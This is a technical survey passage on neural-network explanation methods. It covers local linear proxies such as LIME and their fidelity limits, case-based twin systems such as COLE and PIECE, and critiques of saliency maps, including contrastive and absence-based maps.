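If these methods approximate the network in different neighbourhoods, their maps can disagree without any of them being wrong. Han and colleagues state this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any proxy of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. If a proxy g* has error at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, then however small ε is, there is another neighbourhood of x₀ in which the largest error of g* is at least d.

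The proof constructs the second neighbourhood by drawing a straight line from x₀ to the input at which g* is most wrong. The points on that line form the neighbourhood, so it contains the worst error of g*. By definition, d is no larger than the worst error of any proxy of this type, so the worst error of g* is at least d.

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, every linear proxy has an absolute error of at least 0.25 somewhere, so d is 0.25 under that error measure. The gradient at (1, 1) corresponds to the constant proxy g = 1, which is exact near (1, 1), but its error rises to 1 along the line to (0, 0).

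The second neighbourhood may extend far from the image, so the theorem does not show that a proxy fails nearby. The theorem is also trivial when d is zero, as it is for a linear model. In practice, it means that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until one has specified a neighbourhood. Han and colleagues illustrated this by altering the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the output little. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the input gradient did best.

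### Should a proxy recover a linear model?

Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by a principle of model recovery. If the model is itself of the proxy's type, the method should return that model. For f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (5, 1), the input gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, 2 and 3. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight times its input, 10 and 3, which reverses the order of importance. For continuous inputs, they therefore recommend the first three methods, or versions of the others that skip multiplying by the input. For inputs that are truly on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. For discrete inputs with more than two values, none of the eight methods satisfies the principle.

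They also show that switching features off can miss a continuous model's behaviour entirely. The function sin(πx) is 0 at x = 1 and at x = 0, so any method that compares only those two points gives x no importance, although the output rises to 1 halfway between them.

That is a good argument against using two points to describe a curve, but the principle as a whole favours sensitivity over contribution. The scores 10 and 3 correctly divide the output of 13 between the two inputs. They are also the weights of an exact proxy, 10z₁ + 3z₂, where each z is 1 if its input is present and 0 if absent.

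### Does a proxy explain the network or itself?

A common objection is that explaining a proxy doesn't explain the network it approximates. Galinkin argues that a picture of LIME's weights describes the surrogate model near one input but doesn't show how the larger model reached its prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists among LIME's drawbacks that its linear approximation can be very different from the network. Han and colleagues' result means the objection also applies to gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, whose scores are likewise weights of a linear formula.

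Ribeiro and colleagues reply that one can measure the difference. LIME has the network's outputs for all the altered copies, so it can estimate how well the formula fits them and show the user the result. It can also add features until the fit is good enough, try a different type of proxy, or show no explanation. But the estimate needs copies that were not used to fit the formula, and Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME do not set any aside for testing, so the formula may overfit.

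When researchers do measure fidelity, it is often poor. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested LIME on tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. On a wine dataset, LIME at its default kernel width predicted a neural network's probabilities with an RMSE of 0.499. Always guessing 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the default width, three quarters of the square root of the number of features, is too large to count as local. At a width of 0.1 the error fell to 0.064, though, as in the two-input example, a small error in a narrow neighbourhood may not mean much.

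Much of the error came from LIME's sampling. LEMON, which keeps the linear formula but draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood, had an RMSE 47% lower than LIME's on average. Shrestha and colleagues' own method, HF-LIME, shares this kind of sampling but replaces the straight line with joined line segments, and it reduced the error by 65%. The comparison favours both methods, because the test points came from the same kind of sampling as their training points. HF-LIME's formula is also harder to turn into a heatmap, because a feature no longer has a single weight.

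A fidelity score can also mislead people about the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear proxy to it. The proxy matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. The network itself reached 0.87, and an ordinary linear model trained on the costs reached 0.78. A proxy meant to explain the network doesn't have to predict costs well, but anyone who used it to learn what drives insurance costs would have done better to fit a linear model directly to the costs.

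Another of Eshbaugh's experiments poses a bigger problem for the reply. A linear proxy for a network trained on house prices in middle-income areas of California had a fidelity of about 0.65 in those areas and in the richest tenth of areas, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. A user who knew only the first figure would trust the proxy in the poorest areas, where it no longer described the network well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* therefore distinguishes empirical fidelity, which holds on a finite set of points, from functional equivalence, in which the proxy and the model agree on every input in a stated domain.

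Even a functionally equivalent proxy can misrepresent how the network computes its answers. For inputs that are on or off, the rules "if x₁ is on, answer 1; otherwise, if x₂ is on, answer 1; otherwise, answer 0" agree with the network's function, min(1, x₁ + x₂), in all four cases. Their fidelity is 100%, well above that of the linear proxy. But the rules use x₂ only when x₁ is off, whereas the network adds the two inputs and treats them alike.

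## Explanation by example and twin systems

Besides a formula or a tree, a proxy model can be the training cases themselves, with a rule that finds the cases most similar to a new input and predicts their label. Such a proxy explains a decision by showing those cases. Offering them as an explanation implies that the network treats the new input like those cases, but this is vague without saying in what respect. The network may represent them similarly, score them for similar reasons, or merely give them the same label. Other kinds of examples support claims about how training shaped the network or how it would classify an altered input.

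### Four kinds of example

The most common kind of example is the nearest neighbour, usually a case whose hidden-layer activations are close to those of the query (the case being explained). A close neighbour shows that the trained network represents the two cases similarly, but not that training on the neighbour contributed to this, since a case the network never trained on could be just as close.

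Influence functions address the effect of training. In Koh and Liang's method, which *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) summarises, one first estimates how the network's parameters would change if a training case changed. One then estimates how this would alter the loss on the query, where the loss is the measure of error that training minimises. For removing a case z from n training cases, the standard estimate is

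change in loss on the query ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one case with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The estimate can be rough. Suppose a model's only parameter is the number it predicts for every input, and training sets it to the mean of the training values. If those values are 1, 2 and 6, the model predicts 3. The part of the formula that concerns parameters, H⁻¹∇L(z)/n, implies that removing the 6 would lower the prediction to 2, but retraining without it gives 1.5. The estimate improves with more training cases because removing any one of them changes the model less. The formula does not require an influential case to resemble the query.

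A prototype network learns a limited set of typical cases, called prototypes, and classifies an input by its similarity to them, so the similarity is a step in the computation. According to *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), an early version by Li and colleagues needed an extra network to turn its prototypes back into images. It worked on MNIST but reportedly failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, uses parts of images as prototypes and matches each one to a real training image. The 2019 paper, which proposes a rival method, describes such networks as promising but difficult to train and less accurate than standard ones.

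Counterfactual examples show altered inputs that change the outcome, while semi-factual examples show altered inputs that leave it the same. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that predicts a farm's grass yield for the coming week at 23 tons. A factual example would be a past week with similar weather and fertiliser use that yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual would be that the yield would rise to 28 tons with twice the fertiliser. A semi-factual would be that the yield would still be 23 tons even with twice the fertiliser, which would warn the farmer against over-fertilising.

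| Example | Claim about the network |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | It represents or scores this case much as it does the query |
| Influential training case | Training without this case would have changed its output for the query |
| Prototype | Similarity to this case is part of how it computes the class score |
| Counterfactual | It would give this altered version of the query a different class |
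| Semi-factual | It would give this altered version the same class |

### What makes a system a twin

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and reusing their solutions, sometimes after adapting them. A twin system uses it to explain a neural network. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, set five conditions:

- The system combines a neural network with case-based reasoning in order to be both accurate and interpretable.
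- The two run side by side as separate modules.
- Both use the same dataset.
- A description of what the network has learned, typically a set of feature weights, guides the retrieval of cases.
- The network makes the predictions, and the case-based reasoner explains them.

For example, if a network that predicts house prices depends more on location than on floor space, its twin should retrieve houses in similar locations even if their sizes differ somewhat. The prices of those houses then serve as grounds for the prediction. Keane and Kenny add that this works only if the network is reasonably accurate, the weights reflect what the network computes, and the user knows enough about houses to see how the retrieved ones relate to the query.

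Many systems combine a neural network with a case-based reasoner without meeting the conditions for a twin system. In some, the network only extracts features and the case-based reasoner makes the predictions, so the network makes no decision to explain. Several systems for forecasting sea temperatures, oil spills and red tides alternate between the two modules, and both make predictions.

In 2021, Keane and colleagues loosened the definition of a twin system. The network may now supply feature importances or just its predictions, and the twin may use these to adapt cases as well as retrieve them. The explanations may be factual, counterfactual or semi-factual. The new definition covers the group's newer methods, but a twin that receives only predictions is less closely tied to the network.

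### From sensitivity weights to a local linear model

Researchers had combined neural networks with case-based reasoning since 1989, but Keane and Kenny date the first true twins to 1999. Shin, Park and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea built them for semiconductor yield data and then for standard benchmarks. They compared four ways of extracting feature weights, of which "sensitivity" and "activity" seemed to do best. They calculated the sensitivity weight by setting a feature to zero in every training case and averaging the absolute change in the network's prediction.

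That procedure is occlusion averaged over a dataset, and it produces one global set of weights for all queries. With the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the four training cases (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each input gets a weight of 0.25, because removing it changes the output in one of the four cases. But at (1, 0), only x₁ matters. Park and colleagues later found that local weights, computed separately for each query, worked much better. However, they trained their network to produce weights instead of predictions, so the method could not explain an existing network.

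Also in 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed the search by hidden-layer activations that Lipton describes, for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They reported no detailed results or user trials, but later reviews often cite them as the source of case-based explanation and omit the Korean work.

In 2005, Nugent and Cunningham in Ireland used local weights to explain an existing network. They fitted a linear model to the network's behaviour around a query from a blood-alcohol dataset and used the coefficients as weights for retrieving cases. LIME fitted local linear models in much the same way eleven years later, without citing them. The Irish group also proposed showing a case closer to the decision boundary than the query, instead of the query's nearest neighbour. If a network predicts that someone who had four drinks is under the driving limit, the case of a similar person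 who had five and was still under the limit supports the prediction better than the case of one who had four.

Keane and Kenny based this history on 1,102 Google Scholar results that they checked in early 2019. They selected 379 papers and read 90 in full. Only 34 described true twins, covering 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

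### Retrieval by contributions

Kenny and Keane introduced Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE) in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. Two cases can have similar activations for reasons unrelated to the decision, so COLE compares their features' contributions to the decision instead. In a network whose last hidden layer connects directly to the class scores, a feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class.

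Suppose the query has activations (2, 1, 5) and the predicted class has weights (3, 2, 0). The third feature, perhaps a green background, is strongly active but has no effect on this class's score.

| Case | Activations | Contributions | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1, 5) | (6, 2, 0) | – | – |
| A | (2, 1, 0) | (6, 2, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 6 |

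A search by activations returns case B, which shares the query's background but has a class score of only 2, compared with the query's 8. A search by contributions returns case A, which also scores 8, and for the same reasons as the query.

If several layers separate the features from the output, no single weight connects a feature to the class, so COLE takes the contributions from layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. A saliency map would display these scores, but COLE uses them as coordinates to search for neighbouring training cases. It computes them once for every training case, which took a laptop just under two hours for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 features each. Weighting a new query then took less than 30 seconds, and finding its neighbours took less than 0.05 seconds.

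Other researchers have varied both the contributions and the distance. *NObSP* (2026) compares contribution vectors by the angle between them, which captures the relative importance of the features but not the strength of the evidence. For example, it treats (6, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) as identical, although the first adds up to a score of 8 and the second to 4. DEEL's *COLE*, a guide to a software version of the method, recommends multiplying activations by gradients and says the original paper found this best. However, DeepLIFT ranked first in the 2019 experiments. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the nearest equivalent tested to multiplying activations by gradients, came last of the three COLE variants.

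### How closely twins match their networks

Kenny and Keane measured a twin's fidelity by how often it agreed with the network on test cases. They chose datasets with many features, on which a plain nearest-neighbour search was relatively inaccurate, so that good weights would make a visible difference. They also removed the training cases that the network misclassified. Keeping those cases lowered agreement but did not noticeably change the ranking of the methods.

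Their first experiment used small networks with one hidden layer on seven tabular datasets. The table gives results for three of them (positions in the game Connect-4, nursery-school applications and breast cancer) and the average for all seven.

| Weighting | Connect-4 | Nursery | Breast cancer | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.790 | 0.895 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity (global) | 0.849 | 0.966 | 0.877 | 0.944 |
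| Perturbation by 20% (global) | 0.861 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| Local linear model, using LIME | 0.834 | 0.878 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| COLE with relevance propagation | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.979 |
| COLE with Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.987 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.990 |

Local weights alone were not enough, since on average both global methods did better than the local linear model. That model computes weights only for the query and applies them to every training case, whereas COLE computes contributions separately for each training case.

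The second experiment used convolutional networks and compared a search by activations with COLE using DeepLIFT. On MNIST, activations already gave an agreement of 0.996, leaving little to improve. Agreement rose from 0.952 to 0.999 on photographs of clothing, and from 0.783 to almost 1 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 features. The largest gain came with features from InceptionResNetV2, a pretrained network with 572 layers, where agreement rose from 0.705 to 0.984. Keane and colleagues report that contributions also gave good results in tests published in 2021, which included regression as well as classification.

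Part of this agreement may come from the way COLE selects weights. In tasks with several classes, it computes each case's contributions to the class the network predicts for that case. Suppose a second class in the worked example has weights (0, 1, 1). The network gives case B a score of 6 for that class and 2 for the first, so COLE uses B's contributions to the second class, (0, 1, 5). B's distance from the query then rises from 6 to 7.9. The distance between cases in different classes therefore partly reflects the classes the network has already predicted for them.

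On the four two-class datasets, the networks had a single output, so COLE had no class to select. DeepLIFT contributions averaged 0.983 on these datasets, compared with 0.947 for the unweighted search. On the three multi-class datasets, DeepLIFT contributions averaged 1.000 and the unweighted search averaged 0.863. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in a multi-class output layer explain the higher scores. The near-perfect scores do not show that the training cases could reproduce the network's decisions without the network.

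A twin can also explain a prediction by showing a case from a different class. In *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, Bayrak and Bach (2023) keep a separate collection of cases for each class and weight the features in each by their Shapley values for that class. The system shows the most similar case across all the collections, as support if its class matches the network's prediction and as a contrast otherwise. The cases shown supported 1,930 of 1,950 network decisions about wine quality, 48 of 69 about the use of a health app, and 10 of 21 about depression.

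Bayrak and Bach argue that the rate of support should roughly match the network's accuracy, which was 0.77 for the wines. As a test of fidelity, this would penalise a perfect twin, because a twin that always agreed with the network would have a rate of 1. It would agree even on the decisions the network got wrong, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

### A 6 read as a 0

Kenny and Keane gave their MNIST twin a handwritten 6 that the network had classified as 0. The three nearest neighbours were all zeros that looked like a 6. In *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), they conclude that the error was reasonable because the network's training data included zeros very like cursive sixes. A saliency map could have marked the strokes that raised the score for 0, but it could not have shown that some training zeros have the same strokes.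 The neighbours also give the user a reason to check the labels of those zeros. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) found that such neighbours can make an error seem more acceptable, based on experiments with 349 people.

A user who sees only the neighbours has to work out what the cases have in common. For another query, a correctly classified 4, Kenny and Keane therefore added a feature activation map to each image. The program computes this map like a class activation map, but it uses the weights for the hidden feature that contributed most to the classification instead of the weights for the class. In the query and its three neighbours, the maps marked the gap at the top of the 4. The nearest case from another class was a 9, where a stroke closes the gap.

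The feature activation map was a reasonable idea, but nobody had compared it with alternatives until Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) did so in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, using ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. They hid either the region each method marked or everything else, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. Class activation mapping did best overall, and feature activation maps did somewhat worse.

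They also proposed a way to link separate parts of an image to the training data. The program selects the highest-scoring cell of the query's activation map and searches the 50 nearest training images for the most similar cell. It considers only cells that scored highly in their own images, to avoid matching the query's evidence to irrelevant background. For a leopard that a network had classified as a cheetah, the method linked three regions, including spots, to similar regions in training images of cheetahs. For a zebra that a network had classified as a fence, a version based on superpixels linked blue background and grass to training images of fences, which suggests that the network had learned to associate such scenery with fences.

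### Counterfactuals built from cases and maps

Native Guide, by Delaney and colleagues, uses a saliency map to construct a counterfactual for a time series, such as a recording of a heartbeat. As Keane and colleagues describe it, the method first retrieves the query's nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar training case from another class. For a heartbeat that the network classifies as normal, this could be a recording of a heart attack. Class activation mapping then scores each moment of the series to locate the stretch that best distinguishes the classes. The method uses these scores and the retrieved recording to alter one continuous stretch of the query. If the network's layers are inaccessible, Shapley values can provide the scores instead.

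On several standard time-series datasets, Native Guide produced plausible counterfactuals, while methods that use numerical optimisation often failed to. The saliency map only guides the search, so whatever the map's quality, anyone can check the counterfactual by running the network on it and seeing whether the class changes. A poor map would more likely lead to a counterfactual that alters more of the signal than necessary.

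For tabular data, Keane and Smyth developed a method in 2020 that needs only the network's predictions. It looks for pairs of past cases that belong to different classes but differ in at most two features. Suppose two loan applicants were alike except in income and debt, and only one received a loan. For a new applicant who resembles the rejected one, the method substitutes the successful applicant's income and debt. Each substituted value comes from a real case, though the resulting combination may not match any real applicant.

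*On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) presents PIECE, a method that alters features inside the network. Suppose a network misclassifies an 8 as a 3. PIECE models how the activations of the last hidden layer vary among the training 8s, then looks for activations in the query image that would be exceptional for an 8. If a feature is 0 in the query but almost always active in the training 8s, with an average of 4, PIECE changes the 0 to 4. It changes one feature at a time, starting with the most exceptional, and a generative model turns the altered features into an image. The image is a counterfactual once the network classifies it as an 8. The last image before the class changes is a semi-factual, which shows how far the digit could change and still be classified as a 3.

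In two experiments, PIECE generated the most plausible counterfactuals on several measures and the best semi-factuals. Some of that plausibility comes from the generative model, which keeps the images looking like real digits. An earlier version of PIECE retrieved the training image closest to the altered features instead of generating one. According to *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024), the use of counterfactuals to find semi-factuals dates back to Cummins and Bridge in 2006. They searched the query's own class for a real case between the query and its nearest unlike neighbour, preferably close to that neighbour.

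### Resemblance is not cause

A network classifies a digit using weights fixed during training, without looking up its training cases. The zeros that resemble the misread 6 therefore play no part in the calculation, and the network might have made the same error without them. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* acknowledges this limit by placing twins closer to justification, which offers evidence for an answer, than to transparency, which describes how a system reached it.

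One reply is to base the prediction itself on the nearest neighbours. The classifier in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification* labels images by their nearest neighbours in a stored database and is 79.8% accurate on ImageNet. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) convert an existing network into such a classifier. They use the activations from one layer of an 18-layer ResNet to find the k training images nearest to the query, then predict the most common label among them. With k = 10, each of these images has one tenth of the vote.

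These ten images fully determine the new classifier's prediction, but the ResNet reaches its own prediction in another way. Dong and colleagues find that the two are often equally accurate. This is weaker evidence than agreement on individual images, because two classifiers that are each right about 95% of images can disagree about as many as 10% of them. Dong and colleagues also infer that colour plays a secondary role in the classification of a blue car, because six of its ten neighbours were blue. They did not test this, which would require recolouring the car and running the ResNet again.

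Another reply is to measure how the training data affect the network's decisions. Influence functions estimate this effect for single training cases. Kenny and colleagues instead hid important regions in the training images, trained the network further on the altered images and tested it again. Accuracy on birds fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% after they hid random regions. On ImageNet the difference was smaller, 65.7% against 68.4%. The important regions therefore mattered as a group, but the experiment cannot show that the network learned a feature from the particular image a user sees. Removing individual training cases can miss their effect when they are redundant, as occlusion can with parts of an image. If the training data contain two nearly identical zeros, deleting either may change little, even if deleting both would correct the misread 6.

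A trained network can treat two cases alike even if neither caused the other's classification. One could, for instance, test whether it does by erasing the same stroke from the 6 and from a neighbouring zero and checking whether the score for 0 changes by a similar amount in both.

### Similar in what respect?

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out that finding the cases nearest a query requires choosing both the features that describe the cases and a way to measure distance. Different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision. When Dong and colleagues used early layers of their ResNet, a blue car on a white background had neighbours with similar colours but little consistency in shape. Middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The last layers returned some images that looked quite unlike the query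 but had wheels and the general form of a land vehicle. Moving by one layer can also affect accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 matched the ResNet's at layers 16 and 19 but dropped significantly at layer 15.

People's sense of resemblance cannot settle how to choose neighbours. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) used two vision-language models to compare its method's neighbours with those from ordinary distance measures. The models chose the new method's neighbours in 76.5% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset, the network and which model was judging. These judgements measure how plausible the neighbours are, not how faithful they are to the network.

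Agreement with the network is a better test, because it can show that one set of weights matches the network's decisions more closely than another. But it compares only labels, so for the misread 6, any zero in the training data would have counted as agreement, even a perfectly round one that explains nothing. The evidence that COLE retrieves zeros that explain the error is an argument about contributions and a few pictures. The neighbours must also make sense to the user, and *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) notes that non-experts have had difficulty with COLE's neighbours in unfamiliar domains.

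Even when similarity to stored cases determines the answer, showing those cases may not be enough to explain it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) considers a classifier that labels each digit a 4 or a 9 by copying the label of the most similar training image. Showing that image would reveal everything the classifier used, but a user would still have to find the relevant difference among 784 pixels. The paper therefore computes the smallest change that would make the classifier label one test digit a 9, which involves 13 pixels.

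## What a highlighted region leaves unexplained

A common objection to saliency maps is that they show which part of an image a network used but not how the network used it. Rudin (2018) makes this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It depends on two premises. The first is that a map gives only locations and strengths, and the second is that a reason for a decision also needs content, such as "pointed ears" instead of "this patch", and a rule for how that content counts toward the decision. If both are true, a map alone does not give a reason for the decision.

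### Location, content and rule

How much a highlighted location explains depends on the data. In a table, the location is a column such as blood pressure, so highlighting it also identifies the feature. In a photograph, a single patch has a colour, a texture and an outline, and highlighting it does not show which of these mattered. Some maps show more than the strength of a region's influence. Signed scores show whether a region counts for or against a class, and scores that satisfy completeness divide the output among the regions. But neither property reveals the rule the network uses to combine its inputs, because functions that combine them differently can have the same scores.

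The premise about reasons is weaker, because what counts as a reason depends on what someone wants to know. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow in the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier relied on the animal or the background can learn this from a map that marks only the background. But the map cannot show whether the classifier responded to snow or just to brightness, and the researchers themselves describe the cue as snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

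Rudin accepts that maps can help show which parts of an image a classifier ignores. But a low score doesn't always mean the classifier ignores a region, because gradient and occlusion maps also give low scores to redundant evidence.

### A husky and a flute

Rudin's main example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two attention maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they explain the correct label no better than the wrong one. Rudin also criticises publishing only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem from readers.

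*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether saliency maps change with the class they are meant to explain. It used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds built from five kinds of part. For each bird, the researchers chose two classes, each sharing two parts with the bird that the other class lacked, and checked whether the map for each class gave more weight to that class's parts. Random importance scores would get 0.5, and identical maps would get 0. For a 50-layer ResNet, RISE scored 0.63, Grad-CAM 0.68 and Score-CAM 0.85. The maps therefore vary with the class, but how reliably they do so depends on the method.

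Some of the similarity may come from how the heatmaps are displayed. CAM's raw scores add up to the logit, so two classes with different logits cannot have identical raw maps. But if software divides each map by its highest score, scores of (6, 3) for "husky" and (2, 1) for "flute" produce the same picture.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat Rudin's example as a failure of what they call explanation method robustness. Let z be an input together with its output, X(z) the explanation, and d′ and d measures of distance between cases and between explanations. A robust method satisfies two conditions:

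d′(z₁, z₂) < ε implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

A method should explain similar cases similarly and distinct cases differently. How similar or distinct they must be depends on the context. Schuster and Boge add a further criterion, explanatory robustness, which requires different methods with the same goal to agree about the same case and differ about different cases. They want each method to pass the first test on its own before it is compared with others, because several unreliable methods can agree by accident. Passing both tests would still not prove an explanation correct.

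The husky and flute example violates the condition on distinct cases. Schuster and Boge allow a weaker version, which requires only that similar explanations for distinct cases be improbable, and some exceptions are clearly legitimate. For example, if a network tells a 4 from a 9 by the gap at the top, an unsigned map should mark the gap for both classes. Those maps would fail the strict condition even though they locate the evidence correctly. They would not show whether the network found ink or blank paper there.

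### Why this class, or why this class and not another

Captions also rarely specify which question a saliency map is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and the granularity is either a single class or a group ("why dog?"). The texture of the fur may help separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network chose a dog over a cat, so a viewer who has the wrong question in mind will misread a correct map.

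Most methods explain a single number, and one can adapt them by changing it. The adaptations are as follows, where S_c is the logit of class c.

| Question | Number to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | S_husky |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | S_husky − S_shih-tzu |
| Why car? | sum of the logits of all car classes |
| Why sports car and not another car? | S_sports car − sum of the other car logits |
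| Why car and not truck? | sum of the car logits − sum of the truck logits |

The difference between two logits, S_a − S_b, equals log(p_a / p_b), the logarithm of how many times more probable class a is than class b. This holds because softmax divides both classes by the same total, which cancels. A contrastive version of Grad-CAM computes its weights from the gradient of S_a − S_b instead of S_c. Elisha and colleagues leave out the ReLU because negative scores are informative in a contrast. Differentiation is linear, so the result equals the raw map for a minus the raw map for b.

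Suppose a dog's head contributes 5 to "husky" and 5 to "shih-tzu", while its coat contributes 3 and 1. The ordinary map for "husky" is brightest on the head, but the contrastive map has 0 on the head and 2 on the coat. The coat therefore accounts for the whole difference between the logits, 8 and 6, which makes "husky" about 7.4 times as probable as "shih-tzu". A contrast does not always change how the map looks. Subtracting the flute's (2, 1) from the husky's (6, 3) leaves (4, 2), which looks the same as the original husky map once rescaled.

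A gradient map of a class's log-probability is already contrastive, since

∇ log p_a = ∇S_a − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k

The last term is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Such a map therefore compares the class with other classes to which the network assigns high probability, whereas a map of the logit does not involve other classes.

The formula for contrasting a class with its group is flawed because it subtracts the sum of the other classes' logits. In one example from Elisha and colleagues, the group "car" has ten classes. If wheels raise every car logit by 1, their score for "sports car" is 1 − 9 = −8, as though they were strong evidence against that class. Subtracting the average would give 0.

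### Scores for contrastive and group maps

To evaluate the adapted maps, Elisha and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in steps from 10% to 90% of the image and recorded how the probabilities changed. To test a contrast between two classes, for instance, they removed the pixels that favoured one class and measured the other's lead. They tested four networks on three collections of photographs. These are the scores for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, where higher is better.

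| Method | Class against class | Class against its group | Group | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP, gradient version | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, ranked first throughout. Three members of the team had helped develop it. The ranking is almost the same as in an ordinary deletion test, with only neighbouring methods changing places, so a method that explains "why husky?" well also tends to explain contrasts well.

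The group columns have higher scores, and Elisha and colleagues conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The scores do not support this conclusion, because each column averages different changes in probability. They also come from maps already adapted to each question, so they do not show how much the adaptation helped.

### Texture, absence and joint features

Three kinds of decision show how a highlighted region leaves out the content or rule behind the network's output. They also show where a local linear proxy or a set of neighbouring examples does better than a saliency map.

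If a network recognises a husky by the texture of its coat, a saliency map highlights the coat, but it would do the same if the network had used colour or outline, so the map doesn't show which feature the network used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) attributes part of this problem to relevance propagation, which sums the relevance arriving through many hidden units and so merges their separate roles. The paper proposes passing back only the relevance that flows through chosen units, so that each concept gets its own map.

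LIME would give the coat's superpixel a weight, which adds no information beyond the saliency map. A proxy model could isolate the effect of texture if some of the altered copies smoothed the coat without changing its colour or outline. Neighbouring examples can suggest a reason without altered copies. If they share the coat's texture but differ in colour and pose, texture is a plausible reason for the decision. But they may share other features too, so someone would still have to alter the texture and run the network again to test this.

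It is harder for a saliency map to show that a decision depended on something absent from the image. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. They trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that detected red and blue, and a negative connection to one that detected green. For an image without green, Integrated Gradients marked the red and blue pixels, which raise that output but do not distinguish the classes.

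Hesse and colleagues argue that attribution methods, because of how they are built, can highlight only what is present. This is true of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, which always assigns zero to black pixels. The claim is too strong for plain gradients, which assign a value to every pixel and could show that adding green would lower the score, provided the green channel responds to a slight change.

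Their solution is to compute the map for one class on images of another. When they computed the map for "no green pixel" on an image that contained a green pixel, that pixel received a negative score. The effect also occurs in ordinary classifiers. For each channel in the last layer of VGG19, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. Random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while the patches that activated the channel least lowered it to 0.94. Features of one dog breed suppressed some channels that respond to a similar breed.

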